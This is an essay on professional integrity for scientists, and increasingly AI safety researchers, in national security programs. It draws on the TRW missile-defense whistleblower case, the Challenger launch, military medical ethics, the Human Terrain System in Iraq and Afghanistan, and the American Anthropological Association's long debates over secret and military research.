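# Professional integrity for AI safety researchers in national security programs

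## What does professional integrity ask of a scientist in a national security program?

Professional integrity means keeping to the standards of one's profession even under pressure from an employer, sponsor or superior to break them. Scientists have long had to work out what it requires in national security programs, which military, intelligence or weapons agencies run or fund. Physicists faced this question in weapons laboratories, psychologists at interrogations and anthropologists alongside combat troops. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems fail or cause harm and how to prevent it, now face it too.

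Suppose a researcher tests software that helps soldiers tell hostile vehicles from civilian ones, and finds that it makes many more mistakes in dust. The commander has read the result and wants to use the software in the field anyway, because the unit has nothing better. The test data are secret for good reason, since an enemy who learned of the fault could exploit it. But the secrecy also means the researcher cannot publish the finding or share it with most colleagues or the people who live where the unit patrols.

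Nira Schwartz, a senior engineer at the American defense contractor TRW, described a similar conflict in the 1990s. She said that TRW had misrepresented software meant to distinguish warheads from decoys, that the software failed 90 percent of the time, and that the company fired her when she pressed it to tell the military. TRW denied any improper manipulation of test data and pointed to reviews by two independent panels. In 1996 Schwartz sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when a contractor has defrauded it. Congress's audit office, working mainly from public documents, later bore out many of her concerns, according to Congressman Howard Berman's *Congressman Berman and Senator Grassley Warn Ashcroft Against Misuse of State Secrets* (2003). The Justice Department still asked the court to dismiss the case because it involved state secrets.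 In *Schwartz v. Raytheon Co* (2005), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of her separate suit against another contractor, also on grounds of military secrecy.

### Conscience, law and honest data

Schwartz complained that a product did not work, an objection an engineer could raise whether or not they favored missile defense. Objections of personal conscience depend on the scientist's own moral views. The British philosopher Bernard Williams invented the case of a chemist named George, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells in its entry on integrity. George is a pacifist with young children, poor health and no job. A senior colleague tells him about a job in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. If George turns it down, the job will almost certainly go to someone who will push the work harder. As Williams tells the story,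 George's objection comes from his pacifism, not from any standard of chemistry.

Professional integrity requires more than obeying the law. A commander may have legal authority to field a system with a known fault, and a tester may break no law by keeping quiet about the fault.

Professional integrity requires more than avoiding faked results, which is what regulators usually mean by research integrity. The main American rule for medical research is the Department of Health and Human Services' *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024). The National Law Review's *Long-Awaited Changes to Research Misconduct Rules Have Arrived* (2024) lists the offenses as falsification, fabrication and plagiarism. A weapons tester could fully meet that standard by recording every failure and filing an accurate report, yet stay silent while her superior tells the commander that the tests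 went well.

The professional standard itself is harder to define. Eriksen (2015) starts from two common answers. One is loyalty to the profession's purpose, such as health in medicine. The other is ordinary integrity exercised at work, which means reaching a careful judgment and standing by it under pressure. He tests both on Greg, a fictional doctor loosely modeled on the hero of *House M.D.* Greg is a superb diagnostician who wants neither money nor fame, and he deceives patients and colleagues whenever it helps him solve a case. He serves medicine's purpose and is true to himself, but patients have good reason not to want a doctor like that. Eriksen concludes that both answers are incomplete. Professions ask for the public's trust, which creates expectations that the public is entitled to hold. A professional of integrity lives up to what the profession as a whole has promised.

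In the case of the researcher with the secret test result, the commander and the public can expect that whoever signs off a system has tested it and reported what she found. She may not soften the result or vouch for the system in conditions she never tested. But nobody has promised them a tester who overrides commanders whenever she thinks it best. Confidence in her own judgment, which Greg also has plenty of, would not be enough to justify disabling the software or sending the data to a newspaper.

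Stan Godlovitch, writing about performers, ranks professional integrity below moral integrity and closer to etiquette, because its duties are internal to the profession. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats it as an important part of living morally. The second view is easier to accept for weapons testing than for music, since a tester's lapse can kill people outside the profession.

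### The military doctor

Dual loyalty means owing duties that can conflict to both an employer and the people one's work affects. The standard example is the military doctor, who is both an officer and a physician. The Institute of Medicine's *Military Medical Ethics*, the record of a 2008 workshop in Washington, contains a worked case. A bomb has knocked a soldier unconscious. After six weeks of treatment he is stable, but he still has headaches, fatigue and disturbed sleep, and a second blast could injure him far more severely. In one version he insists on going back to his unit, and in the other he asks for reassignment and the doctor suspects him of exaggerating. Replacements are months away, and the chain of command is pressing the doctor to sign him fit for patrol.

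Medical ethics strongly favors the patient. The World Medical Association holds that medical ethics in armed conflict is identical to medical ethics in peacetime, and Wilson quotes this to doctors in *Dual Loyalty*. The workshop summary also puts the patient first in nearly all circumstances. But Colonel Elspeth Cameron Ritchie, an army psychiatrist, told the workshop that the commander makes the final decision on a return to duty, though commanders usually rely on the doctor's recommendation. A soldier kept from duty may end up out of the service without disability pay, and separation from his unit can also harm him. Ritchie looked for compromises, such as a trial return or a temporary change of job. Some critics of military medicine think no compromise is good enough and that nobody should be both a physician and a soldier.

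A doctor's independence depends a good deal on who the boss is. At the same workshop, Myron Harrison, a health adviser at ExxonMobil, discussed company doctors, who also serve both an employer and a patient. In large firms they typically report to another physician, which partly shields them from business priorities, but in small firms they often report to an executive responsible for profits.

A scientist in a weapons program, like the military doctor, does not make the decision, but the scientist may never meet the people at risk. The injured soldier can describe his headaches to the doctor and say what he wants, while villagers on the route of a patrol with faulty software do not know that the tester exists.

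### Codes and licenses

A professional body is a membership association that speaks for a discipline, as the American Anthropological Association (AAA) does for US anthropologists. Many publish a code of ethics, which states what members must do and what they should aim for. These codes can change a great deal. In 1912 American electrical engineers adopted a code that made the interests of the client or employer an engineer's first professional obligation. By 1977 the leading American engineering code required engineers to hold the safety, health and welfare of the public paramount.

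*Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992) uses the *Challenger* disaster to explain the purpose of such a rule. On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's boosters, recommended against launching the next morning because they feared that the seals between the booster segments would fail in the cold. Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, agreed with them. The Space Center wanted to launch, and Lund's boss asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer. Lund changed his mind. The shuttle exploded during lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

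Luegenbiehl and Davis argue that without a code, an engineer in Lund's position can object only as a private person. Her employer may treat her qualms as a defect, like a tendency to make errors, and replace her with someone who has none. If engineers generally follow a code that puts safety first, her replacement will object too, so she can refuse *as an engineer* with some hope that colleagues will back her. The argument depends on engineers behaving this way. Where they do not, the code has no practical force and she is left with her private judgment. That condition is hard to meet in a young field like AI safety, whose members have had little time to settle what they can expect of one another.

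Engineering codes also fit military work awkwardly. They protect "the public", and Luegenbiehl and Davis point out that the astronauts, who worked for Thiokol's client, may not have counted as part of it. The same doubt applies to soldiers who use a faulty system and to foreigners who live where the soldiers use it. If someone overrules an engineer and so endangers the public, the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers requires the engineer to tell "the appropriate authority", who may be someone other than the employer or client. If the finding is secret, that authority must also have permission to hear it.

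A professional body's power to enforce its code depends largely on whether its members need a license to work. Doctors do, and a licensing board can take a doctor's license away for serious misconduct. Anthropologists, physicists and AI researchers don't need a license, and most American engineers don't have one. An association in these fields can at most expel a member, who can still keep working.

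The American Anthropological Association (AAA) stopped judging ethics complaints in 1995. In the 1990s a commission reviewed its procedure for judging them, and the *Final Report of the Commission to Review the AAA Statements on Ethics* found that no case had ever reached the last stage and that the association had never imposed a sanction. The association lacked the money and expertise for fair hearings, and its code had no legal standing. The principles it later issued confirm that it does not rule on complaints (American Anthropological Association, 2012). In *Ethics, Anthropology, and Adjudication*, written while he chaired the association's ethics committee, Black defends this policy by arguing that a verdict oversimplifies hard cases, such as those where sparing one group harms another. He concedes that many people who write to the committee want a ruling rather than advice.

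AI researchers' lack of a license also makes it harder for them to refuse. A doctor pressured to sign a form can reply that signing might end her career in medicine, while an AI researcher can point only to her own judgment and whatever support her colleagues give her.

### Degrees of involvement and secrecy

Scientists are least involved in a national security program when they work under an open grant, in which an agency pays and the scientist stays at a university and publishes the results. Occasional advising involves them more. In 1985 David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, sat on a panel that advised the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense) on software for "Star Wars", the planned shield against nuclear missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* gives the pay as $1,000 a day. Parnas resigned that June and explained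 in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* why nobody could trust the software. He had secret military clearances, as the New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985) noted, but his central point was that nobody could ever test such a system realistically. He could make that argument in public, whereas Schwartz's case depended on how one particular piece of software had performed.

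Secret consulting comes next, and sometimes the consultant is the one who wants the secrecy. CEAUSSIC, the American Anthropological Association's commission on work with military and intelligence agencies, heard from military sources that a small but significant percentage of their academic consultants asked not to be named (*AAA Commission on the Engagement of Anthropology*, 2007). A staff scientist is tied more closely to the agency, which controls her salary and often her publications. The closest involvement is placement with an operating unit, as in the Human Terrain System (HTS), which put social scientists with US combat units in Iraq and Afghanistan from 2007 to 2014.

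Distance is only a rough guide to the ethical risk. CEAUSSIC compared two anthropologists. One helps special forces bring medical supplies to a remote town in northern Afghanistan and agrees not to publish about it, but hides nothing from the townspeople. The other advises decision makers on how to infiltrate local institutions in a combat zone, which she might do without leaving her office. The commission's rule of thumb was that ethical violations become more likely as secrecy and the danger to the people studied increase. Kerry Fosher, a commission member, drew up a table of eleven features to consider, including who pays, who benefits and who does not know. The combination that worried her most included original fieldwork for a US security agency, with the sponsor hidden from both the people studied and other scholars.

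Governments classify secret information by marking it according to the damage its release could do. The levels in the United States are confidential, secret and top secret. A security clearance is official permission to see classified information. The government can refuse or withdraw a clearance, and a staff scientist may lose her job as a result. The secrecy agreements that come with a clearance can bind her after she leaves.

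In compartmented work, the agency splits a secret project so that each participant knows only a part and may not know its purpose. Someone who measures how well a program recognizes faces might not know whether the work will help find hostages or choose targets. The American Anthropological Association's commission found it hard to see how research on human beings could be ethical under such conditions, because a researcher who does not know how her findings will be used cannot explain the risks to the people she studies.

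### AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers test what AI models can do and how they go wrong. Some measure whether a model could help a novice carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. Others try to break a model's safeguards before an attacker does, or examine its internal workings for the causes of bad behavior. Alignment researchers try to make a model pursue what its developers or users intend.

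Security agencies need these skills partly because they want to use AI themselves, and a model that performs well in a laboratory may fail in the field, especially when an enemy is trying to make it fail. Agencies also want to know what hostile states, criminals or terrorists could do with the most capable models. Studying this is part of the work of two government bodies that test such models, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If a researcher finds a way to make a model ignore its safeguards, the discovery can alert the company that built the model to a flaw, but others could use it to attack anyone who relies on the model. An agency may therefore want to classify the results that a safety researcher would most like to share with colleagues.

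## What happened to the social scientists embedded with US combat brigades?

The Human Terrain System (HTS) sent social scientists to advise commanders about people whom their soldiers might pay, search, arrest or shoot. The anthropologist Montgomery McFate and the retired army colonel Steve Fondacaro, who created the program and ran it for its first four years, hoped it would lead to less shooting. In the military journal PRISM, they explain why they created it with a story from early in the Iraq war. Many Shia families fly black flags from their houses as a religious symbol, but many marines assumed that a black flag meant the opposite of a white flag of surrender and mistook the families for enemies.

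### From a database to thirty teams

In 2005 McFate and Andrea Jackson proposed in the army journal *Military Review* that the Pentagon set up an office to supply troops with cultural knowledge. McFate was already helping to build a database on the tribes, leaders and religious divisions of Diyala province in Iraq. When her group asked American intelligence agencies about Diyala's tribes, some said there were seven and others said there were hundreds. The group's own survey tentatively counted 87 major ones. Fondacaro tried out a prototype in Iraq that autumn and decided it would probably end up as "an expensive footrest". Brigade staffs already had more gadgets than they could use, and they lacked the background to judge the information in the database. He concluded that brigades needed social scientists on their staffs.

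In 2006 the army backed a $20 million trial with five teams. The first arrived at a base in Khost, in eastern Afghanistan, on February 7, 2007, according to Sims in *The Human Terrain System* (2015). A few months later the command in charge of both wars raised the order to 26 teams, because it wanted one with every army brigade, marine regiment and division. McFate and Fondacaro called this a "catastrophic success" because they could not refuse the order or slow it down. By 2010 the program had 30 teams, more than 530 staff and a budget of $150 million a year.

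A brigade had about 3,000 soldiers, and a team had five to nine members. The historian Brian Price (2017), in *Human Terrain at the Crossroads*, describes a team as one or two academic social scientists, several analysts who gathered information, one or two people who managed the data, and a leader who was generally a serving or retired officer. The social scientists therefore usually reported to someone with a military background rather than to another scholar.

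The defense company BAE Systems had the contract to find recruits. Clifton Green, a former personnel manager of the program, recalls in *Turnaround* (2015) that many new employees were never interviewed, and that some were excellent while others should not have been there. The anthropologist Roberto González, a longtime opponent of the program, writes in *The Rise and Fall of the Human Terrain System* (CounterPunch, 2015) that few of the academics were anthropologists, most knew little about Iraq or Afghanistan, and very few spoke a local language.

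The program also had trouble keeping honest records. Green writes that employees in the war zones regularly claimed to work more than 12 hours a day, seven days a week, and that some padded their timesheets while doing little. One team leader who limited the hours his staff could claim was removed by a manager who had no legal power to fire him. He may have been punished for his integrity, but Michael Davies (2016), in *Institutional Failure*, describes a leader, possibly the same man, as a disaster who kept his team out of meetings and off missions until the brigade commander demanded his removal.

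Until 2009 the team members were contractors. Then a new agreement put American contractors in Iraq under Iraqi law, and the army, fearing arrests, gave the team members until the end of May to become government employees or go home. More than a third of the deployed staff quit. World Politics Review's *War is Boring*, reporting from Kandahar, called the pay cut that came with the change disastrous. For those who stayed, the army was now their legal employer as well as their customer.

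### The commander's question

Newsweek (2013) describes the first team, known as AF1. A former Special Forces officer led the team, which worked for Colonel Marty Schweitzer's brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division. The team's social scientist, a West Point graduate who had studied anthropology, called herself a "high-risk ethnographer" and asked reporters to identify her only as Tracy.

A commander might want to know who really led a district, or why farmers who had taken American aid were still hostile. These are ordinary questions for a social scientist, but the brigade chose them and would act on the answers. The program let Schweitzer decide where the team should sit, and he put it in his intelligence office. He later called this "dead wrong". According to McFate and Fondacaro, the placement led to too much secrecy and risked drawing the team into choosing targets for attack. They thought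 a team belonged with the staff who planned repairs, farm projects and other nonlethal work.

*The Truth About Human Terrain Teams* (Davies 2013) reports that some commanders elsewhere demanded help with targeting and that their teams refused. The teams could appeal to more than private conscience, because the program's managers had defined targeting as outside its mission. But they still depended on those same commanders for food, transport and protection.

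### The patrol and the interview

Social scientists could rarely visit a village unless soldiers went with them. Pacific Standard's *Social Scientists Under Fire* describes the usual outing in one Afghan district as a long walk through a quiet village, with a few conversations, a lot of notes and some photographs. Team members were civilians, but they went armed and in uniform. Even Davies, who defends the program, questioned this arrangement.

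Going with a patrol affected what people said. In the spring of 2011, a team member named Ryan Evans was crossing a wheat field in Helmand province with a British company, which kept off the footpaths for fear of buried bombs. An aid program had been paying farmers there to grow wheat instead of opium poppies. Sims recounts how an Afghan sitting nearby shouted that the British had wanted the farmer to grow wheat, and now the same soldiers were walking through it. Evans learned something useful about the district from this complaint, but his own patrol had prompted it by trampling the crop.

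Informed consent means agreeing freely to take part in research, knowing who is asking, why, and how the results will be used. An Afghan farmer could see who was asking, since the interviewer had arrived with a foreign army, but he was much less likely to know where his answers would go. It was also unclear whether he was free to decline. He might fear that silence would look like sympathy for the insurgents, or that if he talked, the insurgents would come for him after the patrol left. He might also hope for money or a favor. An honest interviewer could explain her purpose through an interpreter and accept a refusal, but she could not remove the pressure of having soldiers present, because she needed their protection.

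One brigade commander in Iraq told an army investigator that his team's surveys had made local people anxious. A panel of the American Anthropological Association concluded that fieldwork where coercion is always possible could not count as legitimate anthropology, according to ArtsJournal's *Panel*.

University researchers normally need an ethics board's approval before they interview people. González and the anthropologist David Price argue in CounterPunch's *Remaking the Human Terrain* that HTS avoided such review and ignored their profession's code. One of the program's own social scientists, quoted by McFate and Fondacaro, thought the word "research" was a mistake. The scientist wrote from Afghanistan in 2009 that the teams did "fairly generic data collection and analysis" and that calling it social science invited needless criticism.

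McFate and Fondacaro answer that the Pentagon had only two labels for such work, intelligence and social science. They admit that the intelligence label would have made funding easier to get. They chose social science because the teams gathered and analyzed their own material, as academics do, and looked for broad context rather than facts about particular suspects. That is a fair description of the method, but a program that claimed the standing of social science had little basis for skipping the review and consent that social scientists expect of one another.

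### The report and the database

Back at the base, the team turned its notes into advice. One member traced a network of irrigation workers on whom a district's economy depended, and persuaded the unit to stop interfering with the water. Another found that the army's purchases of building material were driving up local prices so fast that residents thought the soldiers meant to starve them. Davies uses both cases to argue that a good researcher did not need to be an Afghanistan expert. The cases also show how the people interviewed could benefit from the work.

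Other teams spent their time compiling basic profiles of one village after another. A commander compared this to "using a squirt gun to fight a forest fire".

The writer of a report had some power to protect her sources. Kathleen Reedy, who served on teams in both countries, told McFate and Fondacaro that the teams, like any other researchers, controlled their data until they distributed it, and that she could make sure nobody received information she did not intend them to have. Her account deserves weight because she did the work. It also means that a villager's safety depended largely on the care of whoever interviewed him, in a program that had hired some of its people without meeting them. Leaving out the villager's name would not protect a neighbor he had described as powerful or hostile.

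The program meant to store its findings in a software package called the Mapping the Human Terrain Toolkit. The program's 2007 plan, quoted in Major Grant Fawcett's *Cultural Understanding in Counterinsurgency* (2009), defined human terrain as information about security, beliefs, organizations and "authority figures", tied to places, dates and relationships so that users could map it. McFate and Fondacaro list the toolkit among their achievements. Brian Price judges that it was cumbersome and failed to connect with the army's main intelligence system. Major Kevin Golinghorst found in *Mapping the Human Terrain in Afghanistan* (2010) that the toolkit and the database of the army's civil affairs units used different formats, although both held information about the same civilians.

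The reports circulated more widely. Slides from a Human Terrain System briefing list the military networks that carried them, including the secret one and a reporting database that troops and intelligence staff used in both wars. Brian Price, who wanted an archive open to academics, writes that nearly all the material was marked at least "For Official Use Only", and much of it was secret. An intelligence officer with the right login could therefore read what a villager had said, but most scholars, Afghan officials and the villager could not. The secrecy also kept outside social scientists from checking the work.

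### Three deaths and a killing

In May 2008 a roadside bomb in Khost killed Michael Bhatia, a political scientist. The following month a bomb in a council building in Baghdad killed Nicole Suveges, another political scientist. That November, in a village in Kandahar province, Paula Loyd was interviewing a man about the price of fuel when he doused her with fuel and set her on fire. She died of her burns in January 2009.

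Her teammate Don Ayala, a former Army Ranger, helped catch the attacker, Abdul Salam. Salam was in handcuffs and had a right to protection whatever he had done. When Ayala learned how badly Loyd was hurt, he shot Salam in the head, killing him before he could stand trial for the attack. Ayala pleaded guilty to voluntary manslaughter in a federal court in Virginia. In May 2009 the judge sentenced him to five years' probation and a $12,500 fine.

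Some critics blamed the deaths on the rush to fill posts, arguing that BAE Systems had not trained people well enough for the danger. Training could have reduced the risk only so far, because the job required talking to strangers in a war zone. Insurgents also took some members hostage, according to a 2010 Wired report, *Hundreds of Army Social Scientists Unqualified, Former Boss Says*.

### Less force or better targets?

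McFate and Fondacaro defend the program mainly by arguing that soldiers who understand people have less reason to shoot them. "Perhaps naively, we believed that sociocultural understanding restrains violence rather than enables it," they write. They quote a Special Forces officer who thought troops would have spared more than one wedding party if they had known guests fire guns in celebration. A commander whose brigade worked with a team in Iraq in 2008 told them that, because of the team's information, "we've changed to nonlethal options" on some problems. He said he would use a platoon of infantry to stop anyone who tried to take the team away.

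If he was right, anthropologists who stayed away were also morally responsible for the consequences of their choice, because the brigade would patrol the district with or without them and might do so in ignorance.

The critics reply that knowing who matters in a district and where to find them is also useful for killing or capturing them. González and David Price collected job advertisements from 2015, after the program had closed, in which contractors for the US Special Operations Command sought "Human Terrain Analysts". One wanted someone to apply social and cultural knowledge "to intelligence collection and targeting". These jobs belonged to other programs, so they prove nothing about what the HTS teams did, but they do show that people who worked on targeting saw a use for this kind of knowledge. González also cites a report that at least one HTS employee had helped with interrogations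 in Afghanistan.

McFate and Fondacaro point out that intelligence officers can read any published ethnography, and they doubt that a report on Afghan property law or the tribal structure of Mosul would help anyone plan a killing. They are probably right about property law, but a record of local authority figures and their relationships could help, and the program's own 2007 plan called for one. Davies found that only a tiny minority of commanders valued the teams mainly as an aid to targeting insurgents. But researchers did not control who read their reports after handing them over, and a later commander could have other priorities.

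Both sides could be right about different districts. One commander might read a description of a family network and decide to negotiate with an elder, while another might use the same description to raid the elder's house.

### What the evaluations found

By early 2010 complaints about fraud, racism and sexual harassment had reached the army's inspectors and Congress. Congress held back tens of millions of dollars and ordered an assessment from the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a research organization that works for the military. CNA asked commanders how much their teams had helped the mission and sorted the staff by academic field. It reported in 2010 that most of the commanders valued their teams. Davies, who draws on the report, notes that the analysts had little time with the program and lumped together results from Iraq and Afghanistan, two very different wars.

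Faculty from West Point had reached the same conclusion about commanders after visiting Iraq in 2008, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, another research body that serves the Pentagon, did so in 2011.

The most complete study of the teams' performance came from the National Defense University in 2013. Christopher Lamb, James Douglas Orton, Davies and Theodore Pikulsky spent more than a year on it, though the program refused to deal with them directly. They combined the commanders' assessments from the three earlier studies with their own interviews, and looked closely at teams in Afghanistan during the program's early years. A large majority of the commanders called their teams effective, and many wanted more teams. Team members judged their own work more harshly than the commanders did.

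Lamb and his colleagues nevertheless concluded that the teams "collectively were unable to make a major contribution to the counterinsurgency effort", the campaign to defeat the rebels by winning over the population. *USA Today* quoted the line in 2013 to help portray the program as a failure. Davies protested that the newspaper had taken it out of context, since the study put much of the blame on an army that had never really adopted this way of fighting. The two findings are compatible, because a commander can value good advice in his own district while the war as a whole goes badly.

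Commanders were fairly consistent about what they valued. They told interviewers that the teams gave them more accurate information than soldiers could gather between other duties, and a view of the population that intelligence officers, busy with the enemy, did not have time to form. A marine officer wanted the team kept at some distance from intelligence because too much agreement led to bad plans. Some commanders also relied on teams that stayed in place when one brigade replaced another.

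The teams that failed often had bad leaders, feuding or unqualified members, or a commander interested only in fighting. A good team could also shrink to one person as others finished their tours.

Sims's 2015 monograph for the Army War College is based on interviews with former team members, program documents and material released under the Freedom of Information Act. He found that in both countries civilians had trouble fitting into a brigade's planning cycle, careful research took longer than officers could wait, and staff often did not know what to do with very local detail. He still thought the army should keep a small capability of this kind.

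None of these studies could show that the teams reduced violence. They mostly measured commanders' opinions, and a commander who found a team helpful could not know what would have happened without it. An officer of the 101st Airborne Division told McFate and Fondacaro that his team's information had prevented violence on an election day. He may have been right, but the day could have been peaceful for other reasons.

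In 2007 Schweitzer told the New York Times that his brigade's combat operations had fallen by 60 percent since his team arrived. That figure measured the brigade's activity, not how many people were hurt, and one brigade's experience could not separate the team's effect from everything else that changed that year. A fair test would have compared similar brigades with and without teams, but the command's decision to send a team to every brigade made that comparison difficult. In Iraq, the expansion also coincided with a large increase in American troops. Brian Price concedes that the teams' contributions are hard to quantify, as is progress in counterinsurgency generally.

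Harm to the people interviewed is even harder to judge, because the evaluators asked commanders and team members. An informant whom insurgents punished for talking would not appear in a survey of American officers. Davies complained in 2016 that the program's opponents had offered little evidence of harm, and he called for a proper study of how the teams had handled ethics in the field. Without such a study, there is less reason to accept the confident claims on either side.

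### A quiet end

McFate and Fondacaro left in 2010. Under a new director, Colonel Sharon Hamilton, the managers fired more than a dozen people, tightened hiring and made most staff reapply before another tour. In 2011 another contractor, CGI Federal, won a $227 million contract to manage the program. Green reports that 61 percent fewer recruits dropped out of training, and that army auditors found the organization well run in 2014. His former job gives him a reason to present the changes as a success, but he is candid about how bad things had been.

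HTS closed on September 30, 2014, and hardly anyone noticed. When González telephoned its Kansas headquarters early in 2015, nobody answered. An army spokesman confirmed the closure in a two-line email that June. World Politics Review's *Pentagon’s Decision to Cut Human Terrain System Short-Sighted* argues that the program ended quietly because it had created few jobs in congressional districts and bought no expensive equipment, so politicians and lobbyists had little reason to defend it.

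González puts the total cost at more than $725 million, and Green at almost $800 million. They disagree more seriously about what the program achieved, and observers still argue over why it ended. González cites its poor reputation, the departure of troops and a fashion for drones and data. Davies says commanders stopped asking for teams once American brigades left combat in Afghanistan. The timing supports him, although scandal may help explain why no other part of the military took the program over.

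Some officers had opposed HTS for reasons unrelated to research ethics. Ben Connable argued in the U.S. Army's *All our eggs in a broken basket* that hiring outsiders was a quick fix that undermined the forces' efforts to train their own people in foreign cultures. The army put little in place of HTS, though it kept a small office in Kansas that answers questions from units preparing to go abroad. Gary Phillips, a senior intelligence adviser at the army command that had run HTS, said his command should never again send social scientists to a battlefield, because it was not equipped to look after them.

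## How has the anthropologists' association responded to war work since 1919?

The American Anthropological Association had been arguing about war work for almost ninety years when the first Human Terrain team reached Afghanistan. In that time it had punished a member for denouncing spies, adopted and later dropped a rule against secret research, and stopped judging complaints against its members.

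### Boas and the spies

Franz Boas, who taught at Columbia University, did more than anyone else to make anthropology an academic discipline in the United States. In a letter to The Nation on December 20, 1919, a year after the First World War ended, he accused four unnamed anthropologists of spying in Central America while claiming to do research. He wrote that they had "prostituted science" and that every country would now distrust foreign researchers who came to do honest work.

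Ten days later the association's governing council met at Harvard and censured him. The majority called his charge unjustified. Boas lost his seat on the council and also had to leave the National Research Council. The anthropologist David Price identifies the four as Samuel Lothrop, Sylvanus Morley, Herbert Spinden and John Mason in *Anthropologists as Spies*, published in The Nation in 2000. The first three voted for the censure. Mason did not, and he later apologized to Boas in a letter, explaining that he had spied out of patriotic duty. Historians have disagreed about the names, and Browman's *Spying by American Archaeologists in World War I* revisits the question.

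Price thinks the council cared less about whether the charge was true than about whether the publicity would make fieldwork harder. Old grudges also played a part. Leslie Spier, who attended the meeting as a young man, described it in a 1951 letter that Price reproduced in *The Shameful Business* (2001). Spier recalled that Charles Walcott, head of the Smithsonian Institution and a bitter enemy of Boas, took the opportunity to have a colleague bring the motion. Spier thought many of the others were "simply recording the customary patriotic attitude of the day".

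During the debate, Spier asked whether the association's constitution allowed it to concern itself with outside affairs. Thirty-two years later, he still believed that what members did elsewhere was none of its business. Other anthropologists have concluded from 1919 that the association should have condemned the spying.

Lothrop spied again during the Second World War. FBI files that Price obtained show that he worked for the bureau in Lima from December 1940 while pretending to do archaeology. By August 1941 he was afraid that somebody would ask "why an archaeologist spends most of his time in towns asking questions". Price argues that anthropologists took the censure of Boas to mean that spying under cover of research was acceptable. That may be true, but Lothrop had already spied once before the vote and might have done so again without it.

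Members at the association's 2004 annual meeting voted to withdraw the 1919 censure of Franz Boas, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Anthropologists Act to Revoke 1919 Censure of Franz Boas* (2004), and the full membership did so by ballot in June 2005. Their resolution, the American Anthropological Association's *Uncensoring Franz Boas* (2005), repudiates the 1919 motion entirely and notes that the association had repudiated other cases of anthropologists acting as spies. However, the association's code of ethics at the time did not specifically ban spying, because members had removed the relevant clauses years earlier.

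### Project Camelot and the Beals report

About half of America's anthropologists contributed to the war effort in the Second World War, and few colleagues objected. In 1948 the association's council urged sponsors to guarantee researchers complete freedom to publish. A few years later, its executive board made a secret agreement with the CIA. The agency supplied staff and computers to compile a directory of the association's members, listing the regions they knew, the languages they spoke and the subjects they studied. The CIA kept a copy, but what it did with the directory is still unknown.

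In 1964 the US Army began recruiting scholars for Project Camelot, a study of what causes revolts and what governments can do to prevent them. The army set aside between four and six million dollars and expected the work to take about 140 person-years. Chile was the test case. In 1965 Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist, made the project public, and after an outcry the Pentagon canceled it. It is unclear whether the planners meant to conceal the army's sponsorship or managed the project badly. Either way, a Chilean could have answered a scholar's questions without knowing that they came from a foreign army.

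The association's fellows asked the executive board to investigate. Ralph Beals of the University of California at Los Angeles, a former president of the association, led the inquiry and presented his report in November 1966. According to *Secret Role for Scientists Is Deplored*, a newspaper report from the time, he thought it "perfectly acceptable" for the government to hire anthropologists to provide data on other cultures, as long as they disclosed the research's sponsor and purpose. But he found that some anthropologists were working, knowingly or unknowingly, as full-time or part-time intelligence agents, and he warned that foreign countries would restrict fieldwork in response.

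Beals was also uneasy about the government's remedy for Camelot, a new federal council that reviewed foreign research funded by government agencies. According to *Anthropologists' Debate*, another press report, he had found no censorship so far, but the reviews had already delayed some anthropologists' work and could turn into censorship later. He did not think they would necessarily prevent another Camelot.

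At the association's 1966 meeting in Pittsburgh, members agreed to draw up ethical guidelines for scholars on government contracts but clashed sharply over a resolution on the Vietnam War. Henry Raymont reported in the New York Times that senior members could not remember a more turbulent meeting. The association condemned the war that year.

In 1967 the association's fellows adopted a statement declaring that "constraint, deception, and secrecy have no place in science" and that universities should not lend themselves to clandestine activities. This was close to what Boas had written in 1919. The statement had little immediate effect on the government's plans, and similar collaborations continued, according to the American University archive's page *Letter in Protest of SORO*. SORO was the campus research office caught up in the Camelot scandal.

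### The Thailand documents

After the 1967 statement, the board set up an ethics committee chaired by Eric Wolf. In 1970 Wolf and another member, Joseph Jorgensen, received copies of papers that someone had taken from the office of Michael Moerman, an anthropologist at the University of California at Los Angeles. The papers implicated several social scientists in secret work against insurgents in Thailand. Wolf and Jorgensen, who had both left the committee by then, summarized the papers in the New York Review of Books later that year.

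They had good reason to speak, because if the papers were accurate, soldiers might act on what villagers had told an anthropologist, and no member of the association could have warned the villagers without knowing about the work. But the evidence was stolen, and the accused had not had a hearing. The committee's authority to accuse people was also doubtful. A reply in The New York Review of Books quoted the board's instructions to the committee, which were to consider the association's earlier statements on ethics and make recommendations to the board.

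The association then appointed a fact-finding committee under Margaret Mead, the best-known anthropologist in the country. The committee found that the accused anthropologists had done nothing wrong. After a bitter debate at the 1971 annual meeting, the members voted to reject its report. Price, who sympathizes with Wolf and Jorgensen, writes that the committee had maneuvered to reach its finding. He also quotes the historian Eric Wakin, who saw the vote as a revolt of younger anthropologists against the values of their elders. Rejecting the report did not amount to finding the accused guilty, and nobody was penalized.

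The dispute had a more lasting result in the Principles of Professional Responsibility, which the association's council adopted in May 1971, a few months before that vote. Under the principles, anthropologists' first responsibility was to the people they studied. They were to do everything in their power to protect those people's physical, social and psychological welfare, and to give sponsors only reports that were also available to the public. Under the section on governments, they were to agree to "no secret research, no secret reports or debriefings of any kind". A Human Terrain report kept on the military's secret network would clearly have violated these rules, even if its author had been careful with names.

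### A softer code and no court

The ban on secret research did not last. A 1984 revision changed the code considerably, and by 1990 anthropologists were "under no professional obligation" to debrief government officials unless they had agreed to do so in their terms of employment. Gerald Berreman, a critic, called the new outlook "Reaganethics". Price thought the revised code could be read to mean that anthropologists did not have to be spies unless they wanted to be or had signed a contract.

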